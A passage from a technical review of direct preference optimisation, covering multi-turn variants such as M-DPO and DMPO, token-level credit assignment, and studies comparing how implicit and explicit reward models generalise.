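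Rafailov and colleagues had hoped that the token-level derivation would let DPO work in these settings. They suggested extending it to conversation trees, and wrote that training on the full trajectories of agents, such as those that browse the web, "could learn optimal exploration behaviour". Their derivation assumes deterministic transitions, so it supports these hopes only where the environment's text is fully predictable.

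Xiong and colleagues chose a task that nearly meets this condition. Their models solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter in up to six rounds, and the model's code normally determines the interpreter's output. When it does, the luck term is zero. Their loss, called multi-turn DPO or M-DPO, is the ordinary DPO loss computed only on the tokens the model wrote, although the printed formula swaps the preferred and rejected trajectories. Putting whole-trajectory probabilities into the 2023 loss gives the same loss, because the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio to the reference. The multi-step derivation adds the condition under which this loss is correct.

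Xiong and colleagues trained four base models on pairs of a right and a wrong solution, with new samples in each round. Leaving out the interpreter's output raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points on GSM8K and by 1.2 to 2.4 on MATH, compared with DPO on all the text. They mention faulty code that produced long, strange error messages, which a model gains nothing from learning to predict. The choice of reference model mattered more. For Gemma-1.1-it-7B, replacing the reference with the latest policy after each round gave 83.9 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 79.9 with the original reference. Only the fixed reference keeps to the original KL-regularised objective.

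For random environments, such as conversations with people, they propose training a value network, estimating the luck term from samples and adding it to the loss as a margin. They didn't test this proposal, which brings back the value network that DPO had made unnecessary and, as they point out, blurs the line between direct preference learning and reinforcement learning.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the penalty instead. Like Nika and colleagues a few months earlier, they penalise the divergence between occupancy measures, the discounted shares of time spent on each state and action. Setting the flow constraints aside, the optimum has a single normalising constant Z for all states:

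r(s, a) = β log( d*(s, a) / d_ref(s, a) ) + β log Z

The constant occurs once per step, so it doesn't cancel between trajectories of different lengths. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each discounted return by the sum of its discount weights. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and drop out of the occupancy ratio. The result, DMPO, is a DPO loss in which the log-ratio of step t, counted from 0 in a trajectory of T steps, has the weight

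φ(t, T) = γ^t (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

The first action always has a weight of 1, and later actions have smaller weights. As γ approaches 1, the weights in a ten-step trajectory approach 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, so the loss differs from DPO's even in this limit.

This doesn't remove the luck. An agent can't freely choose how often a shortcut works, so the formula for the optimum may describe occupancies that no policy can achieve. The shortcut example has only one real choice, with a weight of 1, so DMPO gives the same 66 per cent as DPO. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their optimum isn't always attainable and state that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in general dynamic environments. They regard DMPO as a good approximation.

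The DMPO experiments used a simulated shop, a text-based science laboratory and household tasks. When the rejected trajectories included repeated actions and meaningless words, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.025 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. With cleaner data, DMPO scored 0.724 on familiar science tasks, against 0.685 for ETO, an earlier method that alternates exploration with plain DPO. The two methods scored almost the same on the shopping tasks and on unfamiliar science tasks. A small γ worked best with the noisy data and a larger one with the clean data. Lower weights for the late, degenerate part of failed trajectories can explain this pattern. The experiments don't isolate the effect of random replies.

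Later work disagrees about DMPO. *SDPO* (2025), which trains social agents on segments of conversations, finds a mistake in how DMPO applies the Bradley-Terry model and objects that the length normalisation is never justified. SDPO's loss coincides with ETO's plain sum of log-ratios when both segments in a pair have the same number of rounds. Equal numbers of rounds make a per-step constant cancel, but one segment may still get luckier replies from the other speaker. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) uses DMPO to train agents that work in a computer terminal, on pairs of trajectories scored by automatically generated tests. It justifies the choice by calling plain DPO a single-step bandit method that ignores the changing state of the environment. That criticism is too broad, because a changing state does no harm to DPO if the agent's text is enough to predict it. Where the text isn't enough, DMPO's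 weights don't supply the missing term.

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains agents with reinforcement learning. It extends GRPO to search tasks with many tool calls, where a single advantage for the whole trajectory penalises a useful early search as much as the later mistake. After each call, a frozen copy of the initial model computes the average log-probability per token of the correct answer. If d_k is the negative of that number after k calls, plus a small constant, the next call receives a credit of log(d_k / d_{k+1}). A call that halves d_k therefore receives log 2, and the credits telescope, so redundant calls can't inflate the total. The method adds this credit to GRPO's usual advantage and, like M-DPO, excludes the tools' output from the loss. On a closed-web search benchmark, Qwen3-4B improved from 7.2 to 35.6 and a 30-billion-parameter model from 8.4 to 42.6.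 These gains are measured against the models before this training, so they include whatever improvement the final reward alone would have produced.

TRACE's credit for a call also includes luck, because it depends on the page the call returned. But Tao and colleagues sample new trajectories from the current policy, so this luck mainly adds noise. The conversation trees that Rafailov and colleagues had in mind could help DPO in a similar way, provided that each tree contains several replies to the same message. The average outcome over those replies estimates the message's expected value, which a comparison of two single conversations does not provide.

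## How reliable the learned token credit is (2024 to 2026)

Comparisons that cover every response determine the optimal advantage of each token, as the two-token example showed. But real datasets usually contain only one or a few pairs per prompt, and DPO's loss for a pair depends only on the difference between two sums of log-ratios. Many ways of dividing those sums among the tokens fit the data equally well, so a single token's score depends on how the network generalises from other text.

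### Many splits of one sum

Suppose the data for the two-token model contain only comparisons of aa with ba, and people prefer aa four times in five, as the rewards in that example predict. The DPO loss is then lowest at any margin of ln 4, or 1.39. All four policies in this table reach it:

| Policy | First a in aa | Second a in aa | First b in ba | Second a in ba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.69 | 0 |
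| All credit on the first token | 0.47 | 0 | −0.92 | 0 |
| All credit on the second token | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | −0.92 |
| Gradient descent from the reference policy | 0.36 | 0.18 | −0.56 | −0.29 |

The second and third policies give aa the same total, 0.47, and ba the same total, −0.92, but they assign the credit to opposite tokens. More comparisons of aa with ba would not distinguish the two policies, but comparisons of aa with ab would, because those responses differ only in their second token. The second policy predicts that people prefer aa to ab 50 per cent of the time and the third predicts 80 per cent, while the true figure is 67 per cent. The last row shows the result of DPO when every choice has a separate logit. DPO penalises the second token of ba, even though that token did no harm.

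Under this ambiguity, both the log-ratios and the policies differ, whereas potential-based shaping changes the true rewards but leaves the optimal log-ratios unchanged. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, call such token credit "weakly identified" and warn that it may reflect formatting or other features that happen to correlate with success. Shared parameters can help, as they presumably did with the planted errors in Reddit summaries, but they don't guarantee the same result on other text.

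### Ranking new responses

One can check whether the sum of the token scores ranks new responses correctly before asking whether the individual scores are right. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO generalises beyond its training distribution compared with an explicit reward model, although their early results suggested little difference.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic comparison of DPO's implicit reward models with explicitly trained ones, using Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Neither kind had an advantage on held-out pairs from the training dataset, but the explicit model was more accurate in over 90 per cent of experiments on other datasets. The implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3 per cent on average and by 7 per cent at most. Gemma-2B also gained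 more from two further rounds of DPO when the explicit model labelled the fresh responses. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1 to 13.9 per cent, compared with a rise to 11.1 per cent when the implicit model labelled them.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. In one experiment the training data came from UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish, which changed the tokens but kept the meaning. Mathematics and programming questions tested a change of subject. In the other experiment, the models trained on mathematics, a second mathematics dataset provided the change in wording, and chat and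 programming provided the change of subject. Average accuracy in per cent was:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Changed subject | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Changed wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
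| Mathematics | Changed subject | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit reward models rely more on superficial features of the tokens than explicit ones do. The mathematics results support this strongly, since the implicit models fell from near-perfect accuracy to little better than chance when solutions were written differently. The UltraFeedback results are less clear. Changing the wording lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit models' by only 4.4, so the implicit models were worse mainly because they started lower. The researchers argue that ordinary test responses already differ in wording from the training responses, which would explain the lower start.

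After training on UltraFeedback, however, implicit models were almost 10 points more accurate than explicit models on mathematics and programming. The implicit models' reliance on tokens would explain why explicit models have no advantage after a change of subject, but not why they do worse. Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

### How training can lower the reward of a paraphrase

An explicit reward model computes a hidden embedding h of the prompt and complete response, then takes its inner product with a trained vector u. Razin and colleagues analyse one training step on the assumption that the embeddings stay fixed. For an explicit model, only u changes. A step on the pair y_w and y_l, with prompt x, then changes the reward of an unseen response ȳ to a prompt x̄ by

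η g ⟨ h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l) ⟩

where η is the learning rate, g is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong preference, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The tokens matter only through their effect on the embeddings. If a paraphrase has nearly the same embedding as the preferred response, its reward rises too.

For an implicit model, the step changes the vectors that turn embeddings into logits. To first order, the change in reward is

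η g β² [ Σ_k,l ρ_kl(y_w) ⟨ h(x̄, ȳ_<k), h(x, y_w,<l) ⟩ − Σ_k,l ρ_kl(y_l) ⟨ h(x̄, ȳ_<k), h(x, y_l,<l) ⟩ ]

Here k runs over the tokens of the unseen response and l over those of the training response, and the subscripts <k and <l mark the text before each token. The coefficient for a training response v is

ρ_kl(v) = 1[ȳ_k = v_l] − π(ȳ_k | x, v_<l) − π(v_l | x̄, ȳ_<k) + Σ_a π(a | x̄, ȳ_<k) π(a | x, v_<l)

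The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. If they differ, the coefficient can be negative, and a similar embedding then lowers the reward of a response that resembles the preferred one.

One-token answers show the mechanism. Suppose a model gives "Yes" and "Sure" a probability of 0.4 each, and "No" and "Nope" 0.1 each, and is trained on a preference for "Yes" over "No". The step raises the logit of "Yes" by one unit and lowers that of "No" by one. The other two logits don't move, but every log-probability falls by 0.3 units because the probabilities must still sum to one. "Yes" therefore gains 0.7 units and "No" loses 1.3, while "Sure" and "Nope" both lose 0.3. The reward of "Sure", a good answer, has fallen by as much as that of "Nope", so training has not taught the model which of the two is better.

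Razin and colleagues prove that if the embeddings are fixed and all responses have one token, the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50 per cent throughout training, however well the embeddings represent meaning. An explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the direction that best separates preferred from rejected embeddings also separates the new ones. The implicit model has this weakness because it computes the reward from a softmax over particular tokens, as both formulations of DPO do.

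In real training the embeddings change too, so "Sure" could benefit from its similarity to "Yes". To test this, the researchers trained complete networks on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models were right about 2 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so training must have pushed the rewards of many paraphrases the wrong way. This is an extreme case, though, because the models had only eight responses to memorise.

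Two further controls make other explanations less likely. Implicit models without a reference model also differed from explicit models in this way, so subtracting the reference model's log-probability didn't cause the difference. The difference also remained when the researchers trained explicit models on the embeddings of all intermediate tokens, so using the embeddings of unfinished text didn't cause it either.

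### Whether a reward is easier to learn than a Q-function

Another explanation starts from what the two models have to represent. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why RLHF with an explicit reward model often beats DPO, even though both use the same human judgements. Fitting a reward model can lose information about those judgements but can't add any. They prove that, with exact optimisation, RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the reward model can express exactly the rewards that the policy's log-probabilities can. (With a reference policy, the proof also assumes that the policy class contains the optimum.)

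Their experiments on TL;DR nevertheless showed a consistent gap between online and offline training. To keep the optimiser the same, they used the DPO loss in both conditions. In the online condition, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, an explicit reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new training pair. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the offline policy and learned from the same human comparisons. When online training started from the same fine-tuned model as offline DPO, its win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, whatever share of the preference data they used. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with DPO.

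Swamy and colleagues trace this to the soft Q-function. Even when a reward is a simple rule, its Q-function has to account for every continuation, as in the formula for the value of an unfinished response. For example, a reward for solving a maze only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but the Q-function has to rank the directions at every square.

On this account, DPO's logits are a Q-function, so DPO has to learn this complicated function directly from the preferences. RLHF can instead learn a simple reward from them and then optimise a policy for that reward. This narrows the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, so RLHF needs fewer comparisons. The advantage should disappear with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then determine the policy everywhere.

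Several results fit this account. A reward model that scored complete summaries predicted held-out preferences better than one that added up token log-probabilities, and adding DPO's reference term lowered accuracy further. The three models kept the same order at picking the best summary as the number of candidates grew. Reward models much smaller than the policy did about as well at this as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the benefit didn't come simply from more generated data.

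Swamy and colleagues also predicted when the gap should close. Two-word summaries require little planning, and online training improved their win rate by about one point at most. The researchers then replaced the preference judgements with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by the words it shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Judging by this score requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no gain in this case, although a second epoch of ordinary DPO still did.

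The ROUGE-L result also fits Razin and colleagues' account. ROUGE-L rewards particular words, so a model that relies on particular words has no obvious disadvantage. The two-word test is harder to explain that way, but it also changed where the preferences came from and left less room for improvement.

Razin and colleagues tested the idea more directly with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to their start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists know of no efficient way to find one in general. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs in which both responses listed all the vertices but only the preferred one formed a cycle. On new graphs, the implicit model chose correctly 99.3 per cent of the time and the explicit model 98.0 per cent. But the implicit model generated no correct cycles, even for graphs in its training set.

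They also prove that, in general, an implicit model can reward correct responses more than incorrect ones and still rarely generate them. To give every correct response a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one, the model never needs to raise the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model generates a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the trained model may generate one only once in about 45 million.

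The two groups mostly disagree about accuracy. Swamy and colleagues use the difficulty of generation to explain both why RLHF produces better policies than DPO and why implicit models rank complete responses less accurately. Razin and colleagues accept that it may explain the better policies but deny that it explains the less accurate ranking. The Hamiltonian test shows that a model can rank responses accurately without being able to generate them, at least for one artificial task.

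Passing the test doesn't show that the model learned the right Q-function. A network could pass by giving a vertex a high score whenever an edge connects it to the previous one. The sum of these scores would then distinguish complete cycles from other routes without any planning. The optimal advantage is harder to compute, because it must fall as soon as the route can no longer become a complete cycle, even if every edge so far exists. So a model can rank complete responses almost perfectly and still give its tokens the wrong credit.

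### Looking at the tokens themselves

*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) plots a DPO model's token rewards for a pair of responses to a question that asks for five numbers in descending order and then for the first of them. The rewards were nearly uniform. Some wrong tokens, such as "13", got lower rewards, but the model missed subtler differences between the responses. This contrasts with the planted errors that Rafailov and colleagues had highlighted, but one printed pair and three edited summaries are too few to establish a general rate. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the same kind of model ranked 72.2 per cent of complete responses correctly.

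Jiang and colleagues attribute the problem to DPO's plain sum of token log-ratios, which they read as an assumption that all tokens matter equally. The token-level derivation doesn't support that reading, because an important token should have a large log-ratio and an unimportant one a log-ratio near zero, so the sum needs no extra weights. Near-uniform rewards indicate that training didn't produce these values, even though the formula allows them.

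Their method, DPO-BMC, changes both the data and the loss. GPT-4 first corrects only the undesirable parts of the rejected response, using the preferred response as a guide. The corrected version becomes the new preferred response. The loss then gives extra weight to the tokens that differ between the two responses, especially when the model assigns them a low probability. A model trained this way gave high rewards to critical phrases such as "descending order" and penalised incorrect tokens. Its ranking accuracy on complete responses rose by only 1.4 points, to 73.6 per cent.

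With Llama-3-8B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.0 per cent with DPO to 22.4 with the rewritten data and new loss combined. The rewritten data alone achieved 20.6 and the new loss alone 17.7, so most of the gain came from better pairs. One would expect this if the main difficulty is too little information about individual tokens, because two responses that differ in only a few places leave fewer possible explanations for why one is better. The gain on Arena-Hard was much smaller, from 17.6 to 18.1.

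Token rewards also change during training. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, August 2026) tracked the size of each token's implicit reward through a DPO run. The tokens with the largest rewards early and late in training overlapped by only 56 per cent. In a separate run of the paper's own method, the fifth of tokens with the most learned weight at the start had a 33.6 per cent overlap with the top fifth at the end. Choosing a fifth of the tokens at random each time would give 20 per cent.

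Some drift is inevitable, because every implicit reward is zero before the first update and small differences determine the early rankings. Zhao and colleagues found that the rankings gradually settled. They suggest that earlier complaints about high scores for punctuation and line breaks reflect an early stage of training. But their learning rate also fell towards zero, which makes any ranking settle, and a stable ranking can still be wrong. Token rewards varied more over later checkpoints at positions where the reference model's next-token distribution had higher entropy (rank correlation 0.86).

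Se-DPO uses both quantities to weight the tokens during training:

L = −log σ( Σ_t c_t^w r̂_t^w − Σ_t c_t^l r̂_t^l )

Here r̂_t is a token's implicit reward, and w and l mark the preferred and rejected responses. A small network computes each weight c_t from the size of r̂_t and the reference model's entropy, and the weights in a response average 1. Zhao and colleagues derive the idea from a noise model in which the best weight is proportional to the size of the true token reward divided by the variance of its estimate. They acknowledge that with unequal weights, the terms for intermediate prefixes no longer cancel, and that shaping makes token rewards non-unique. They adopt DPO's log-ratio as a convention.

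On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with preferences from a reward model called ArmoRM, Se-DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8 to 50.6 per cent and on Arena-Hard from 36.2 to 43.3 per cent. When the weights were computed only once, early in training, the win rates were just 41.2 and 38.3 per cent. This supports updating the weights, but the results don't establish that the heavily weighted tokens were the ones that mattered. On MT-Bench, which grades answers on an absolute scale, the score fell from 8.2 to 6.9.

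### Supervising every prefix

Implicit process reward models learn from right-or-wrong labels for complete answers, but developers use them to judge single steps. Gao and colleagues want training to match that use. Their implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM) keeps the log-ratio but applies the label to every prefix. For the text up to and including token t, it computes the average

v(t) = (β/t) Σ_{i≤t} log( π(y_i | s_i) / π_ref(y_i | s_i) )

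With l = 1 for a right answer and l = 0 for a wrong one, the loss for an answer of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) Σ_t [ l log σ( v(t) − m ) + (1 − l) log( 1 − σ( v(t) + m ) ) ]

The positive margin m pushes the scores of successful and unsuccessful answers apart. Dividing by t keeps long prefixes from getting extreme scores just because they contain more terms.

The final label given to every prefix records how one continuation ended, so steps in a wrong answer can still be correct. If the training data contain many continuations of the same prefix, their average label estimates the chance that the prefix leads to a correct answer. With long answers, almost every prefix occurs only once, so the network still has to generalise, but the loss now constrains the scores throughout an answer, not only at the end.

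Gao and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of one right and one wrong solution to the same problem. They tested them by choosing the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions and by locating mistakes in ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with marked errors. Its F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones. For two Qwen3 models, the results were:

| Reward model | 0.6B: best solution | 0.6B: ProcessBench F1 | 8B: best solution | 8B: ProcessBench F1 |
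|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.3 | 27.8 | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| Implicit, labels for whole answers | 25.1 | 25.4 | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| Q-RM, explicit | 27.1 | 38.2 | 47.3 | 45.3 |
| IPVRM | 28.1 | 39.1 | 46.8 | 45.6 |

The 0.6-billion-parameter DPO model was almost as good as the explicit model at choosing complete solutions but more than 10 points worse at finding the faulty step. This is the most direct evidence that a model can score whole responses well while assigning credit poorly within them. IPVRM removed that deficit while keeping the log-ratio, so the deficit came at least partly from the training signal. IPVRM also beat the other implicit models on ProcessBench with two Llama models. With the larger Qwen model, the DPO model trailed IPVRM by only 3.2 points.

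ProcessBench solutions are also formatted differently from the training solutions. A model might therefore miss an error either because it never learned to assign credit within an answer or because the wording is unfamiliar, a problem Razin and colleagues describe. Testing on faulty steps in the training format would help separate these explanations.

Even IPVRM's scores aren't exact values. Without the margin, and with unfiltered solutions, the loss's target for v(t) is the log-odds of success. Suppose the chance of success stays at 0.8 whatever token comes next. The log-odds are then ln 4, or about 1.39, so the total before averaging must grow by that amount with every token. Every possible next token would need a higher probability than under the reference model, which is impossible because both sets of probabilities sum to one. Gao and colleagues describe the trained score as a way to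 discriminate between prefixes, not as a calibrated probability.

They also checked the credit for single tokens by stopping solutions at random points, trying the five most likely next tokens and completing each of the 2,500 resulting branches once. The size of a prefix's total score predicted success moderately well, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The change in score due to the latest token had a correlation of only 0.02 with the outcome.

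That low correlation isn't strong evidence against the token scores. If a typical token changes the chance of success by 2 percentage points and about half of all answers are right, even perfect advantages would correlate at only 0.04 with single outcomes. The sampling error with 2,500 branches is about 0.02, so the test can't distinguish perfect token credit from useless credit. Completing each branch many times would make the test more precise.

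The better prefix scores helped as a training signal. Gao and colleagues added token credit to GRPO and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 14.5 per cent without token credit, 14.0 with credit from a DPO model and 16.3 with credit from IPVRM. With the 8-billion-parameter model, credit from DPO raised the average from 33.5 to 34.3 per cent, and credit from IPVRM raised it to 36.3.

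The full method also uses the reward model's scores to update tokens that the policy gave a high probability but didn't sample. This raised the smaller model's average to 16.7 per cent. Part of the gain came from rebalancing the labels as the reward model continued to train, since easy problems produce mostly right answers and hard ones mostly wrong answers. Without the rebalancing, IPVRM scored 15.4 per cent, compared with 14.7 per cent for an implicit model trained only on whole answers.
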